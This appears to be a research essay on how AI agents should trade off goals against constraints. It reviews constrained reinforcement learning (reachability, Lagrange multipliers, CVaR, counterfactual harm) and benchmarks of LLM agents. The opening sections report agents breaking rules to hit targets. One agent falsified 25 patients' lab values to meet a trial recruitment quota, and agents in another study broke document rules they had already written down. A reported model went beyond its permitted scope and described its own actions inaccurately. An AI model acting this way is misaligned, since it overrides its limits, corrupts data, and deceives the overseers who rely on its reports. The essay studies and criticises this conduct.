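Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models in 40 simulated work tasks in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*. Each task gave the agent rules and a performance target, and the data and checking programs had realistic flaws that the agent could exploit. In one task, the agent had to recruit at least 50 eligible patients for a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 patients in the database were eligible. The other 25 had a laboratory value just above the cut-off. MiniMax-M2.7 called those values data-entry errors, with no evidence, and overwrote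 all 25.

Nine of the 12 models broke rules in at least a quarter of their runs. Grok 4.20 had the highest rate, at 62.8%, while GPT-5.5 broke rules in 21.2% of runs. Claude Opus 4.7 broke no rules in its 80 runs, so such behaviour isn't inevitable, though 40 tasks are too few to show that its true rate is zero.

Each task came in two versions. One told the agent that it must reach the target, and the other only mentioned that success depended on it. Across all models, agents broke rules in about 34% of runs in the first version and 29% in the second, so most violations didn't require a direct order. The setting made a larger difference in one comparison, where agents broke rules in 66.7% of runs when preparing data for a journal article but in 4.5% of runs in a very similar task for a grant renewal.

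Ignorance doesn't seem to be the main cause of the violations. When Li and colleagues later asked each model to judge its own runs, seven of the 11 models with violations recognised at least 82% of their violations as unethical. Newer models were not reliably better. Five of nine model families improved and four got worse, although many of the changes were small enough to be chance. Language models did all the scoring, with no human check.

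Li and colleagues conclude that training should teach an agent to treat rules as limits on the strategies it considers, rather than as penalties to weigh against success. Their results are consistent with that advice but don't test it, because they didn't compare training methods.

Making success more valuable can change the robot's choice under a penalty, but not under a limit. With a fixed penalty weight of 1.5, the robot prefers B, which scores −13 to A's −16. If the designer doubles every reward but leaves the harm penalty unchanged, A scores −20 and B −23, so the robot switches to A. With a harm limit of 5 instead, the fair coin toss is still best after the rewards are doubled.

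*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment of roughly this kind. It gave 12 open models office tasks that an agent could complete only by breaking a rule, such as making a payment that needed two signatures and had only one. The agent could always comply by stopping and reporting back. Half the runs added pressure to finish, with instructions to see the task through and up to six automatic reminders when the agent stopped. The experiment also compared putting the rules in the user's instruction with putting them in an internal document. The table gives the average violation rate.

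| Where the rule appeared | Without pressure to finish | With pressure to finish |
|---|---|---|
| User's instruction | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| Internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

When the agents were under pressure to finish, 98.3% of their violations of document rules came after the rule had appeared on their screen. In 87 of 98 such runs that a language model examined, the agent had written the rule down before breaking it. The most common reason the agents gave was the user's goal.

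If the rules had worked as limits, pressure to finish should have made no difference. The increase looks more like a trade-off in which a rule in a document counts for less than the same rule from the user. This is only an analogy, because the experiment doesn't show how the models represent rules. Agents under pressure also worked for longer, so they had more chances to break a rule. The averages also combine very different results, since under pressure gpt-oss-120b broke document rules in 89.7% of runs and GLM 5.3 in 1.0%.

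OpenAI met the same conflict in GPT-6.1 Astra, and said on 28 September 2026 that it had shelved the model's planned October launch. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that during testing the model tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking back, and sometimes described its actions inaccurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* adds that the UK's AI Security Institute had found more out-of-scope actions by GPT-6 Astra than by earlier OpenAI models, in simulations without OpenAI's standard safeguards.

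The press reports give no failure rates for GPT-6.1 Astra, so the result is hard to compare with the benchmarks. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had become less likely to stop before finishing a task, and Jain said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. Jain described this as a trade-off, but OpenAI's decision worked like a limit, since the model's greater persistence did not make up for its failure to stay within scope.

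## What should an agent do when no action satisfies the constraints?

A limit on harm rules out some policies, and in some states it rules out all of them. For example, a car may be too close to an obstacle to stop in time, but it must still act. Such a state is infeasible: no policy can avoid breaking a constraint now or later. An infeasible state differs from a dead end, from which the agent can't reach its goal. After the violation, the agent may be able to return to a state where it can satisfy the constraints.

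### Safe now, but already too late

*Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Ma et al., 2022) distinguishes safe states from feasible ones. A state is safe if it meets the constraint now, and feasible if some policy starting from it can keep meeting the constraint forever. The paper's example of a safe but infeasible state is a car moving fast close to an obstacle.

Suppose the car is travelling at v = 20 m/s and can brake at up to a = 8 m/s². It needs v²/(2a) = 25 m to stop. If the obstacle is 15 m away, the car hasn't hit it yet but will, even under full braking. Half a second earlier, the car was 25 m away, and full braking would just have stopped it in time.

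Braking still makes a large difference. After d metres of braking, the car's speed is √(v² − 2ad), so under full braking it reaches the obstacle at √160, or about 12.6 m/s. The car's kinetic energy is proportional to the square of its speed, so 40% of the original energy remains.

| Braking | Speed at impact | Energy left | Cost of 1 per collision | Cost in proportion to energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
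| None | 20 m/s | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 4 m/s² | 16.7 m/s | 70% | 1 | 0.7 |
| 8 m/s² | 12.6 m/s | 40% | 1 | 0.4 |

A penalty of 1 per collision is the same in all three cases, so if the designer also adds a small penalty for uncomfortable braking, the best policy is not to brake at all. With a graded collision penalty, full braking is best unless the discomfort penalty is very large.

With discounting, even the simple collision cost slightly favours braking, because full braking delays the crash from 0.75 to 0.92 seconds. But this cost would equally favour any other manoeuvre that delayed the crash, including one that made the crash more severe.

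Feasibility also depends on the policy. A policy that never brakes harder than 4 m/s² needs 50 m to stop from 20 m/s, so there are fewer states from which it can keep the car safe. The largest feasible set contains every state from which at least one policy can satisfy the constraint. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the infeasible region by working backwards from the states that break the constraint.

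### What happens to the Lagrange multiplier

The primal-dual learner described in the previous section raises the weight λ on the cost whenever the cost exceeds its limit. If the lowest achievable cost is 2 and the limit is 1, the excess is at least 1 in every round. With a step size of 0.1, λ is at least 100 after 1,000 rounds, and it keeps growing until training stops.

Suppose one policy has a return of −5 and a cost of 2.1, while another has a return of −50 and a cost of 2. The learner prefers the second once λ is above 450, which happens after about 4,100 rounds. Given enough time, it will give up any amount of return for the smallest reduction in cost, and will use return only to choose among the policies with the lowest cost.

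This may be acceptable if the agent can't meet the limit anywhere, but often only some starting states are infeasible. Suppose 90% of trips can have a cost of 0, while the other 10% cost at least 20 each. The average is then at least 2, so a single multiplier applied to every trip grows without bound. The agent becomes extremely cautious even on trips where it could easily meet the limit.

To avoid this, Yu and colleagues give each state its own multiplier, like the state-wise methods described earlier. The multiplier can settle at a finite value in feasible states, but in infeasible states it rises to a cap, so the agent ignores return almost completely there, as they intend.

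With several limits, the result can depend on the units used to measure them. Suppose a robot has to pass through a gap that is slightly too narrow. Route X brings it 2 cm too close to a wall, and route Y brings it 2 cm too close to a cart. Each route exactly meets the other limit. Each limit has its own multiplier, and once both multipliers are large, the robot alternates between the routes, using each about half the time.

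If the designer instead records the distance to the cart in millimetres, each use of Y counts as a violation of 20 and raises the cart's multiplier ten times as much. The multiplier is also applied to a violation ten times as large. The robot therefore takes route X about 100 times for every time it takes Y, even though the physical gap is the same.

Adding up the violations doesn't solve this problem. *Leveraging Constraint Violation Signals For Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Brahmanage, Ling and Kumar, 2025) uses an unweighted sum over all constraints to train a model to produce permitted actions. This works because the sum is zero for exactly those actions in any units. But if an agent used the sum to choose between X and Y, they would tie with the cart's distance in centimetres, while the agent would always choose X with the distance in millimetres.

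### The smallest achievable worst violation

To find out whether a state is feasible, many researchers use Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) calls it one of the most widely used approaches to hard constraints. It starts with a function h(s) that is zero or negative when state s meets the constraint, and positive when it doesn't. The reachability value is

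V(s) = min over policies of [ max over all times t of h(sₜ) ]

where s₀ = s. The maximum is the worst violation along a trajectory, and the minimum selects the policy that makes it as small as possible. If V(s) is zero or negative, the state is feasible. If V(s) is positive, it is the size of the worst violation under the best policy.

For the braking car, let h be minus the distance to the obstacle, and imagine that the car can pass through the obstacle and keep braking. Then V = v²/16 − d. At 20 m/s, V is −5 from 30 m away, 0 from 25 m and +10 from 15 m. The +10 means that the car needs 10 m more to stop than it has. A positive V is also proportional to the kinetic energy the car has left at the obstacle, so with this h, V shows how severe a crash would be as well as whether it can be avoided.

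When each action has a certain outcome, V satisfies a version of Bellman's equation:

V(s) = max{ h(s), min over a of V(s′) }

The usual equation adds the present cost to the future cost, whereas this one takes the larger of the two. A long safe journey therefore can't make up for a crash at the end, though it could if the limit applied to the average cost.

An agent can also use the value to tell when it must be cautious. From 30 m, the car can coast for a quarter of a second and still have room to stop. At 25 m, only full braking keeps V at zero. Yu and colleagues point out that an agent has to take the safest action only at the edge of the feasible set and can pursue return elsewhere inside it.

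Computing V exactly requires a model of the environment, and becomes impractical when the state consists of many numbers. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, identifies finding the largest feasible set as the main challenge. Learning programs usually estimate V with a discounted formula:

V(s) = (1 − γ)h(s) + γ max{ h(s), V(s′) }

This formula mixes in the present value of h, so for a given policy the result can be lower than the true worst violation but never higher. Suppose γ is 0.99, h is −15 now, and the next state has a value of 0.1. The formula gives −0.051, so the program treats the state as feasible although it is just outside the feasible set. A designer can reduce the error by moving γ closer to 1 or by keeping a safety margin.

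### One objective inside the feasible set and another outside

Yu and colleagues use V to split the agent's objective. From feasible starting states, the agent maximises return while keeping the worst violation at or below zero. From infeasible ones, it ignores return and minimises the worst violation. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) uses the same division, because a constraint that must hold at every step cannot be satisfied from an infeasible starting state.

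In the first test, the state was a position and a velocity, both of which had to stay between −5 and 5, and the acceleration could not exceed 0.5. At position 2 and velocity 2, for example, the system needs 4 units to stop but has only 3. The learned feasible set closely matched the one from a standard numerical method.

In a second test, a simulated quadrotor had to follow a circle while keeping its height between 0.5 and 1.5. Following the whole circle exactly would have broken the limit. Over five runs, the method learned a policy with no violations that followed the circle almost as well as the limit allowed. A method with a hand-designed safety function also had no violations, but its quadrotor only flew horizontally because the function treated any vertical movement as unsafe. An ordinary Lagrangian method and a fixed penalty both got higher returns by breaking the limit.

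These results show that the method can find the edge of the feasible set, but they provide less evidence about how well an agent behaves outside it. The method also violated the constraints more often early in training because it explores that edge.

### Worst violation, total violation or probability

Minimising the worst violation can leave an agent violating a constraint forever. Suppose an agent is already violating a constraint by 1 at every step. It could return to the feasible set in five steps, but would violate the constraint by 10 at each of them. The worst violation is 1 if it stays and 10 if it returns, so an agent using this criterion would stay.

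Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, raise this objection to the method of Yu and colleagues. They also point out that the worst violation is a weak learning signal, because it doesn't change when the agent reduces smaller violations. Their method, RESPO, minimises the discounted total of violations when the agent is outside the feasible set. They prove that in a deterministic environment, if the agent can return to the feasible set, the policy with the lowest total takes it there, provided the discount factor is close enough to 1.

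The proviso matters in the example, where the total discounted penalty is 10(1 − γ⁵)/(1 − γ) for returning and 1/(1 − γ) for staying, so the agent returns only if γ is above about 0.979. At γ = 0.95, the penalty is about 45 for returning and 20 for staying, so the agent stays and breaks the constraint forever.

RESPO also uses the probability of a violation, because almost every state carries some risk in an environment with chance events, and requiring certainty would make nearly all of them infeasible. Ganai and colleagues estimate φ(s), the probability that the safest policy will break the constraint at some point after state s. They weight return by 1 − φ and cost by φ. When φ is 0 or 1, this is the split objective. For values in between, it mixes return and cost, so their relative scales matter again, although a Lagrange multiplier adds weight to the cost.

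The three criteria can each favour a different action. Suppose an agent has three options, none of which is sure to avoid a violation:

- A causes one violation of 10.
- B causes a violation of 3 on each of five steps.
- C causes one violation of 60 with a probability of 20%, and otherwise none.

| Option | Expected worst violation | Expected total violation | Probability of any violation |
|---|---|---|---|
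| A | 10 | **10** | 100% |
| B | **3** | 15 | 100% |
| C | 12 | 12 | **20%** |

The best choice is B if the agent minimises the worst violation, A if it minimises the total, and C if it minimises the probability. The right criterion depends on how the harm arises. The worst violation suits damage that depends on a peak, such as the highest temperature a component reaches. The total suits harms that accumulate, such as exposure to a toxic substance. The probability suits cases where any violation is about equally bad, but it can't distinguish between actions that are certain to cause one, such as A and B, just as the simple collision cost couldn't distinguish between braking and not braking.

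In experiments, RESPO generally had the highest returns among the methods with safety constraints, with few or no violations. In PointButton, where a simulated robot must press the right buttons while avoiding obstacles, the method of Yu and colleagues had slightly higher returns but more than three times as many violations. Ganai and colleagues also tested a version of RESPO that minimised the worst violation instead of the total, and its total cost was much higher. This is good evidence that the choice of criterion matters in practice, but standard RESPO minimises total cost, so it had an advantage on that measure, and comparing the worst violations might have given a different result.

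PPO-Lagrangian with its cost limit set to zero had few violations, but its return was also close to zero. One would expect this if the multiplier kept rising because the agent couldn't get its cost down to the limit.

### When every violation counts the same

The split objective also works for agents that learn from a fixed set of records. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model* (Zheng et al., 2024) introduced this approach with a method called FISOR. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar et al., 2026) builds on it with FOCAL.

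FOCAL has an explicit rule for states where no action seems to satisfy the constraints. In each state, the program generates candidate actions (16 in one set of tests) and estimates the worst future violation after each. If any candidates appear feasible, it takes the one among them with the highest estimated return. Otherwise, it takes the candidate with the smallest estimated violation. The rule can only choose among the candidates, and training keeps these close to the recorded actions. If the drivers in the records never braked hard, full braking may never be among the candidates.

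Keswani and colleagues compared eight methods on 26 tasks, and only FISOR and FOCAL stayed within the cost limit on all of them. In the table, a cost of 1 is the limit, and returns are scaled so that 0 is the worst recorded episode and 1 is the best.

| Tasks | FISOR: return | FISOR: cost | FOCAL: return | FOCAL: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium (9 tasks) | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
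| Bullet-Safety-Gym (8 tasks) | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.17 |
| MetaDrive, simulated driving (9 tasks) | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.70 |

FOCAL had higher returns in the first two groups. In simulated driving, its return was about the same as FISOR's, but its cost was nearly three times as high. An agent can stay within the limit here and still commit some violations. The limit in the first group was an average cost of 10 per episode, so a score of 0.39 is a cost of 3.9. The researchers acknowledge that the test doesn't measure whether the agent met its constraint in every state.

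Both methods set h to −1 when the constraint holds and 25 when it doesn't. The large positive number helps the program detect danger early. Under the discounted formula, the value k steps before a violation is 26γᵏ − 1. With γ = 0.99, this is positive up to 324 steps before the violation. If h were 1 for a violation, it would be positive only up to 68 steps before.

A two-valued h works well for finding the feasible set, but it is a poor guide outside that set because it doesn't show how severe a violation is. In the braking example, the exact reachability value would be 25 whether or not the car braked. The discounted value is lower if the crash comes later, so the program would learn to delay the crash instead of making it less severe. During a violation, the formula gives 25 for every action, including one that would end the violation at once.

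Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, use a graded measure instead. They convert the size of a violation into a number s between 0 and 1, and define the long-term risk F as

F(x) = s(x) + γ(1 − s(x)) × (expected F of the next state)

If s is 0.9, the future counts for about a tenth of its usual weight. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that their signal is therefore more useful for avoiding violations than for recovering from them. Although the signal grades violations, it gives the agent the least guidance on what to do next when the current violation is severe.

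One experiment tested the method on emergency braking, from 15 starting states in which the car could still stop. The method stopped the car in time from all 15, at an average cost 1.05% above the best possible. CPO, which builds the constraint into each policy update, also stopped every time, but its average cost was 39.44% above the best possible. PPO-Lagrangian and two other methods each failed to stop from at least one starting state. The experiment shows that a learned policy can crash where a better one would have stopped, but it doesn't test how the methods behave when the car can't stop.

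On four simulated robot tasks, the method had the lowest violation rate on three, sometimes with a considerably lower return. In RacecarGoal, it broke a constraint in 4.49% of episodes and had a return of 13.86. A method that marks feasible regions with a two-valued signal broke one in 83.55% of episodes and had a return of 25.86. The two methods also differ in other ways, so grading may not explain the gap.

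### Putting the constraints in order

Another approach is to rank the objectives. The agent first minimises the violation of the most important constraint. Among the actions that tie, it minimises the violation of the next constraint, and it considers return last. Skalse and colleagues developed learning algorithms for such rankings in 2022. The split objective is a simple case with two levels.

A strict ordering doesn't depend on units, because it doesn't require comparing the sizes of different kinds of violation. If the wall limit ranks above the cart limit, the robot in the narrow gap takes route Y whether the designer measures in centimetres or millimetres. But the robot would also hit the cart to avoid going 1 mm too close to the wall. Minimising the risk of a dead end before anything else has the same drawback.

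Learned estimates almost never tie exactly, so the lower-priority objectives would hardly ever matter. A designer can add a tolerance so that the agent treats small differences as ties. This also prevents some extreme choices, but it can make the agent's decisions depend on options it doesn't take. Suppose three plans exceed the most important limit by 1.0, 1.4 and 1.8 cm and take 3, 2 and 1 minutes. With a tolerance of 0.5 cm from the best available plan, the agent considers the first two and takes the second because it is faster. If the first plan becomes unavailable, the second exceeds the limit by the least, the third comes within the tolerance, and the agent switches to the third.

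Ganai and colleagues ranked three constraints for two simulated drones that had to pass through a tunnel one at a time. The most important was to avoid the walls, the second was to stay more than 0.5 m apart, and the third, a softer one, was to stay within 0.8 m of each other for communication. Their drones never touched the walls and usually kept the minimum distance. As the designers intended, they broke the soft constraint first, moving too far apart to communicate while one waited for the other. Drones trained with the comparison methods hit the wall. However, this is only one demonstration in one environment.

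Robotics researchers have developed similar ideas for planning with known rules. In minimum-violation planning, a program looks for a plan that completes the task while breaking the least important rules for as short a time as possible. If a broken-down lorry blocks a road with a solid centre line, a car may cross the line, but only while it passes the lorry. Rulebooks, which Censi and colleagues proposed in 2019, score how badly a plan breaks each rule and rank the rules, but a designer can leave two rules unranked if nobody can say which matters more. If those two rules favour different plans, the car needs some other way to decide.

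### Stopping or handing over

An agent can often avoid these comparisons by stopping or handing control to a person. A warehouse robot can usually stand still until somebody helps it. Stopping works only if the stopped state is safe and the agent can reach it safely. A drone that switches off its motors falls, and a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway creates a new danger.

The agent must also start the fallback early enough for it to work. Suppose a driver needs 1.5 seconds to take over from the braking car's program. At 20 m/s the car covers 30 m in that time and needs another 25 m to stop, so the program must alert the driver at least 55 m from the obstacle. If it waits until 15 m, the car will hit the obstacle before the driver can take over, so handing over would be worse than braking.

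The relevant feasible set is therefore the set of states from which the fallback still works, which may be much smaller than the largest feasible set. Yu and colleagues describe earlier methods that train a separate backup controller and switch to it when the main policy gets too close to danger. Their own method learns a single policy for both purposes, so it doesn't need a switching rule. But engineers can test a separate controller on its own and keep it simple.

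An agent that does office work can often stop at any point until late in the task. The agents in *Unfinished-Bench* could always report back, so they were never in an infeasible state when they broke a rule. The designer only had to make reporting an acceptable outcome. The car 15 m from the obstacle has no such option. Even if it brakes fully, it will hit the obstacle at 12.6 m/s.

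## How should an agent compare harms and risks when none can be avoided?

When every option does some damage, the designer has to define what makes one option less bad than another, which is harder when the outcomes are uncertain. Suppose option A always loses 10, while option B loses 1 with probability 0.9 and 80 with probability 0.1. B has the smaller average loss, at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 80 = 8.9, but it can lose eight times as much as A.

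### Average loss, worst case and tail

An agent that minimises expected loss, as is standard in reinforcement learning, takes B because it treats a 10% chance of losing 80 as equivalent to a certain loss of 8. This approach is easiest to defend when the agent faces the same choice many times and the losses add up. Even then, after 100 choices there is about a 30% chance that B has lost more in total than A would have, and after 1,000 choices about 8%. The defence doesn't apply if a loss of 80 destroys the robot, because the robot can't make any further choices.

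An agent that minimises the worst possible loss takes A. Because it ignores probabilities, it would still take A, and lose 10 every time, if the chance of losing 80 fell to one in a million.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst fraction q of outcomes, lies between these two. For the worst tenth, B's CVaR is 80 and A's is 10, so the agent takes A. For the worst half, B's CVaR is (0.1 × 80 + 0.4 × 1)/0.5 = 16.8, and the agent still takes A. It switches to B only when q is above about 88%. At q = 100%, CVaR is the ordinary average. Unlike the worst case, CVaR depends on probabilities. If the chance of losing 80 were one in a million, B's CVaR for the worst tenth would be about 1.

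Rockafellar and Uryasev showed in 2000 that CVaR is also the smallest value, over all thresholds z, of

z + E[max(0, L − z)] / q

where L is the total loss. For any fixed z, this is an ordinary expected penalty on the part of the loss above z. A reinforcement learner can therefore minimise it, as long as the state includes the loss so far.

CVaR has its own drawbacks. It ignores everything outside the tail, so an agent that minimises its average loss in the worst tenth of outcomes would rather lose 79 for certain than take B, which nearly always loses 1. It can also make an agent abandon its plan. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of losing nothing and a 10% chance of having to choose between A and B. Before it starts, the worst tenth of outcomes consists of the cases where it has to choose, so it compares the average losses of A and B over all their outcomes and plans to take B. If it recalculates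 when it reaches the choice, the worst tenth of B's outcomes averages a loss of 80, so it takes A. The designer has to decide whether the agent should keep to its original plan.

### Losses the agent did not cause

These measures depend only on which losses occur and how likely they are. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) argue that people also care about what caused a loss. In one of their examples, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return with a mean of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by any number up to 20, make a trade that adds $10 whatever the market does, or cancel the investment and give her back her $80.

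An assistant that maximises the average return multiplies the investment by 20. The standard way to make it more careful is to subtract a multiple of the variance. With a weight of 0.0025 on the variance, doubling the investment scores 100, the trade 85 and cancelling 80. With a weight of 0.004, cancelling scores 80, the trade 70 and the best multiple of the investment 62.5. No weight makes the assistant choose the trade, even though the trade always leaves Alice $10 better off than doing nothing would. An assistant that maximises the average of the worst tenth of returns also cancels, because that average is about −$66 with the trade. Both methods count the market's swings against the assistant as if it had caused them.

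Richens and colleagues therefore compare what happened to a person with what would have happened to the same person, in the same circumstances, under a default action. The counterfactual harm of an action is the expected value of

max(0, utility under the default − actual utility)

and its benefit is the same with the two utilities exchanged. Benefit minus harm equals the difference in expected utility between the action and the default. An agent that only maximises expected utility will therefore accept one more unit of harm for one more unit of benefit. To make it more reluctant, they subtract the harm a second time with a weight λ, the harm aversion:

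V = U − λh

Here U is the person's utility, h is the harm, and V is the harm-penalised utility. The agent now needs 1 + λ units of benefit to make up for each unit of harm.

If the default is to leave Alice's investment alone, the trade causes no harm, while multiplying the investment by 20 causes an expected harm of about $158. The assistant makes the trade if λ is above about 12 and multiplies by 20 if it is below. With λ = 10, the assistant still gambles with twenty times Alice's stake, so a harm-averse assistant may still need to be risk-averse.

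### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

Richens and colleagues' main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction. In total, 80% of patients recover with either treatment.

| Treatment | Recovery | Benefit over no treatment | Harm over no treatment |
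|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 30% | 0 |
| 2 | 80% | 40% | 10% |

Treatment 2, unlike treatment 1, kills some patients who would have recovered untreated. Half of all patients would recover untreated and a fifth are allergic, so if these traits are independent, treatment 2 kills 10% of all patients this way. According to Richens and colleagues, doctors systematically favour treatment 1, and an agent with any positive λ does too. If treatment 1 had a recovery rate of only 75%, the agent would need a λ above 0.5 to choose it.

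A designer could get the same choice from an ordinary reward by penalizing deaths under treatment 2 more heavily, but this works only while treatment 2 is the one that causes the allergic reaction. If the treatments exchange mechanisms, so that treatment 1 causes the reaction instead, both recovery rates are still 80% and the agent's data look the same as before. The agent therefore keeps choosing treatment 1, even though it is now the harmful one.

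Richens and colleagues call an action strictly harmful if some other action has at least as high an expected utility and a lower expected harm. They prove that for any objective that depends only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome, as ordinary rewards do, some change in how actions produce outcomes will make a strictly harmful action maximise that objective. This holds even if the agent retrains in the changed environment. Maximising the harm-penalised utility with a positive λ never selects a strictly harmful action.

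The theorem assumes a single decision, no hidden factor that influences both the action and the outcome, and at least two actions besides the default. The outcome must also matter enough that, for any two of these three actions, the best result of either is better than the worst result of the other, so no action is best regardless of what happens.

The theorem shows only that a harmful change exists, not that it is likely. An agent that maximises the person's own utility can choose a strictly harmful action only if it ties exactly with a less harmful one, because the agent would have chosen the less harmful action if its utility were higher. The result's practical importance depends on how often actions have nearly equal utility but differ greatly in harm.

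Their dose experiment used a model of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, which other researchers had fitted to data from randomised trials. Utility was the reduction in symptoms, and the default was a dose of zero. The dose with the greatest average effect was 19.3 mg a day. With λ = 100, the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. Lowering the dose from 19.3 mg enough to lose 0.2% of the average effect halved the harm, and losing 2% cut it by 90%. "Harm" here means that a patient's symptoms end up worse than they would have been without the drug, so it leaves out side effects. The figures also depend on how the model links one patient's results at two different doses, which no trial can observe.

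### When doing nothing also does damage

What counts as harm depends on the default. Under the same assumptions about the two treatments, one can calculate each option's expected harm relative to each possible default.

| Default | Harm of no treatment | Harm of treatment 1 | Harm of treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0 | 10% |
| Treatment 1 | 30% | 0 | 16% |
| Treatment 2 | 40% | 16% | 0 |

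Any action looks harmless if it is the default against which harm is measured. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, therefore object to using "no treatment" as the default, because a doctor who treats nobody then harms nobody. The objection matters when treatment 1 isn't available. Leaving patients untreated has a harm-penalised utility of 0.5, and treatment 2 has 0.8 − 0.1λ, so an agent with λ above 3 leaves patients untreated, and half of them die instead of a fifth. At λ = 100, the largest weight in the dose experiment, the agent would withhold a treatment that raised recovery from 50% to 80% if more than 0.3% of patients would die with it but recover without it.

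Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a point of comparison, and that which one to use is usually clear from the question. If guidelines require treatment 1 and a doctor does nothing, the natural default is treatment 1, and the doctor has probably harmed the patient. If a passer-by with no duty of care does nothing, the default is no treatment, and they have failed to help but done no harm. This is a sensible account of how people talk, but it requires an agent's designer to decide what the agent owes to whom before any calculation can start.

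Whether an action counts as harmful can depend on the default it is compared with. In an example from *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022), an autonomous car will hit a stationary car in 8 seconds. The car's built-in standard says its driver, Bob, needs 10 seconds to take over, so the car steers into the safety fence and injures him. Bob's utility is 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if the car hits the fence and 0 if it hits the other car. If the default is doing nothing, the car has caused no harm and a benefit of 0.5. Bob says he would have steered around the obstacle if the car had alerted him. If he is right and the default is alerting him, the harm is 0.5.

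Designers face the same problem when they penalise side effects, such as the damaged patterns in SafeLife. In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability, which penalises an agent for losing access to states it could have reached under a default. Attainable utility preservation, published by Turner and colleagues in 2020, instead penalises any increase or decrease in how well the agent could pursue a set of auxiliary goals, compared with doing nothing for one step.

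To see the difference, suppose this is the car's last chance to steer, and we rate how much it can still do afterwards as 1 if it is undamaged, 0.5 if it hits the fence and 0 if it hits the other car.

| What the penalty counts | Do nothing | Steer into the fence | Lower penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses compared with the starting state | 1 | 0.5 | Fence |
| Losses compared with doing nothing | 0 | 0 | Tie |
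| Any change compared with doing nothing | 0 | 0.5 | Do nothing |

Relative reachability counts only losses, so it can use either of the first two rows. Attainable utility preservation corresponds to the last row and creates an incentive for the car to let the worse crash happen. The task reward would have to outweigh that incentive.

The starting state looks like the best default here, but in other cases it gives the agent a reason to prevent changes that have nothing to do with it, such as a person eating a meal. Comparing with a world in which the agent had done nothing from the beginning avoids this. However, an agent that earns a reward for saving a vase may then break it afterwards, because the vase would have broken anyway. Krakovna and colleagues instead compare each step with doing nothing at that step only. This removes the reason to break the vase, but it gives a tie in the car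 example.

### Harm as something an action causes

Beckers and colleagues replace the default action with a default utility, a level of well-being that the person can reasonably expect. An action harms someone if it causes an outcome below that level and some alternative would have led to a better one. The amount of harm is

max(0, min(d, u′) − u)

where u is the actual utility, u′ is the utility under the alternative and d is the default. If several alternatives qualify, the one that gives the largest harm counts.

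*A Causal Analysis of Harm* also uses a broader notion of cause than Richens and colleagues, whose basic definition finds harm only if the person would have been better off under the default. One of the paper's counterexamples is a man who dies of a heart attack a moment before a cannonball hits his body. He would have died anyway, but the heart attack still killed him. The paper's test therefore lets us hold some facts fixed (here, that the cannonball did not kill him) when working out what would have happened without the heart attack. Richens and colleagues handle such cases by following only some of the causal paths from an action to its outcome, but someone has to choose the paths.

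Beckers and colleagues use being cured as the default utility for the two treatments. Treatment 2 causes the death of every allergic patient, including those the disease would have killed, so its harm is 20%. Treatment 1 fails 20% of patients, and treatment 2 would have saved four-fifths of them, so the harm of treatment 1 is 16%. The same rule gives 46% for leaving patients untreated, since half of them die and 92% of those would have survived with at least one of the treatments. Treating nobody is now the most harmful option, which is the ranking one would want for an agent that must choose among all three.

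Richens and colleagues object that this calls treatment 1 harmful although it leaves nobody worse off than no treatment would. They point out that in medicine, people normally call such a drug less effective for some patients, not harmful to them. They also give an example where the broader notion of cause seems to go wrong. A soldier is drowning, and an officer on the bank decides not to swim out to him. An enemy sharpshooter then shoots the soldier. If the officer had tried to rescue him, a second sharpshooter would have killed the soldier instead. The test allows the fact that the second sharpshooter did not shoot to be held fixed, so the officer counts as having harmed the soldier, even though he could not have saved him.

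Beckers and colleagues can answer a similar worry about the car example. If the car could only steer or do nothing, steering into the fence harmed Bob, because the test can hold fixed the fact that the car didn't hit the other vehicle. But it did not *strictly* harm him, since doing nothing would have been worse. If the car could also have alerted Bob, and this would have worked, then it did strictly harm him. The manufacturer and Bob can then see that they disagree about which options the car had. When every option does damage, "harmed but not strictly harmed" seems the more useful verdict, since it records both the injury and the fact that the alternative was worse.

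To compute it, the program may have to check every alternative action and every set of facts it could hold fixed, and the general problem is intractable. Beckers and colleagues expect practical models to have few variables. Richens and colleagues answer that even their own dose model, with its continuous range of doses and outcomes, doesn't fit that description.

### Rankings that go in a circle

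In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) argue against the counterfactual approach itself. They imagine three ways of dealing with latent tuberculosis and score the outcomes from 1 (death) to 6 (cure without side effects).

| Option | Possible outcomes | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | Death (1) for 1/6 of patients; still latent (4) for 5/6 | 3.5 |
| Strong antibiotics | Extensively resistant disease (2) for 1/2; cured with side effects (5) for 1/2 | 3.5 |
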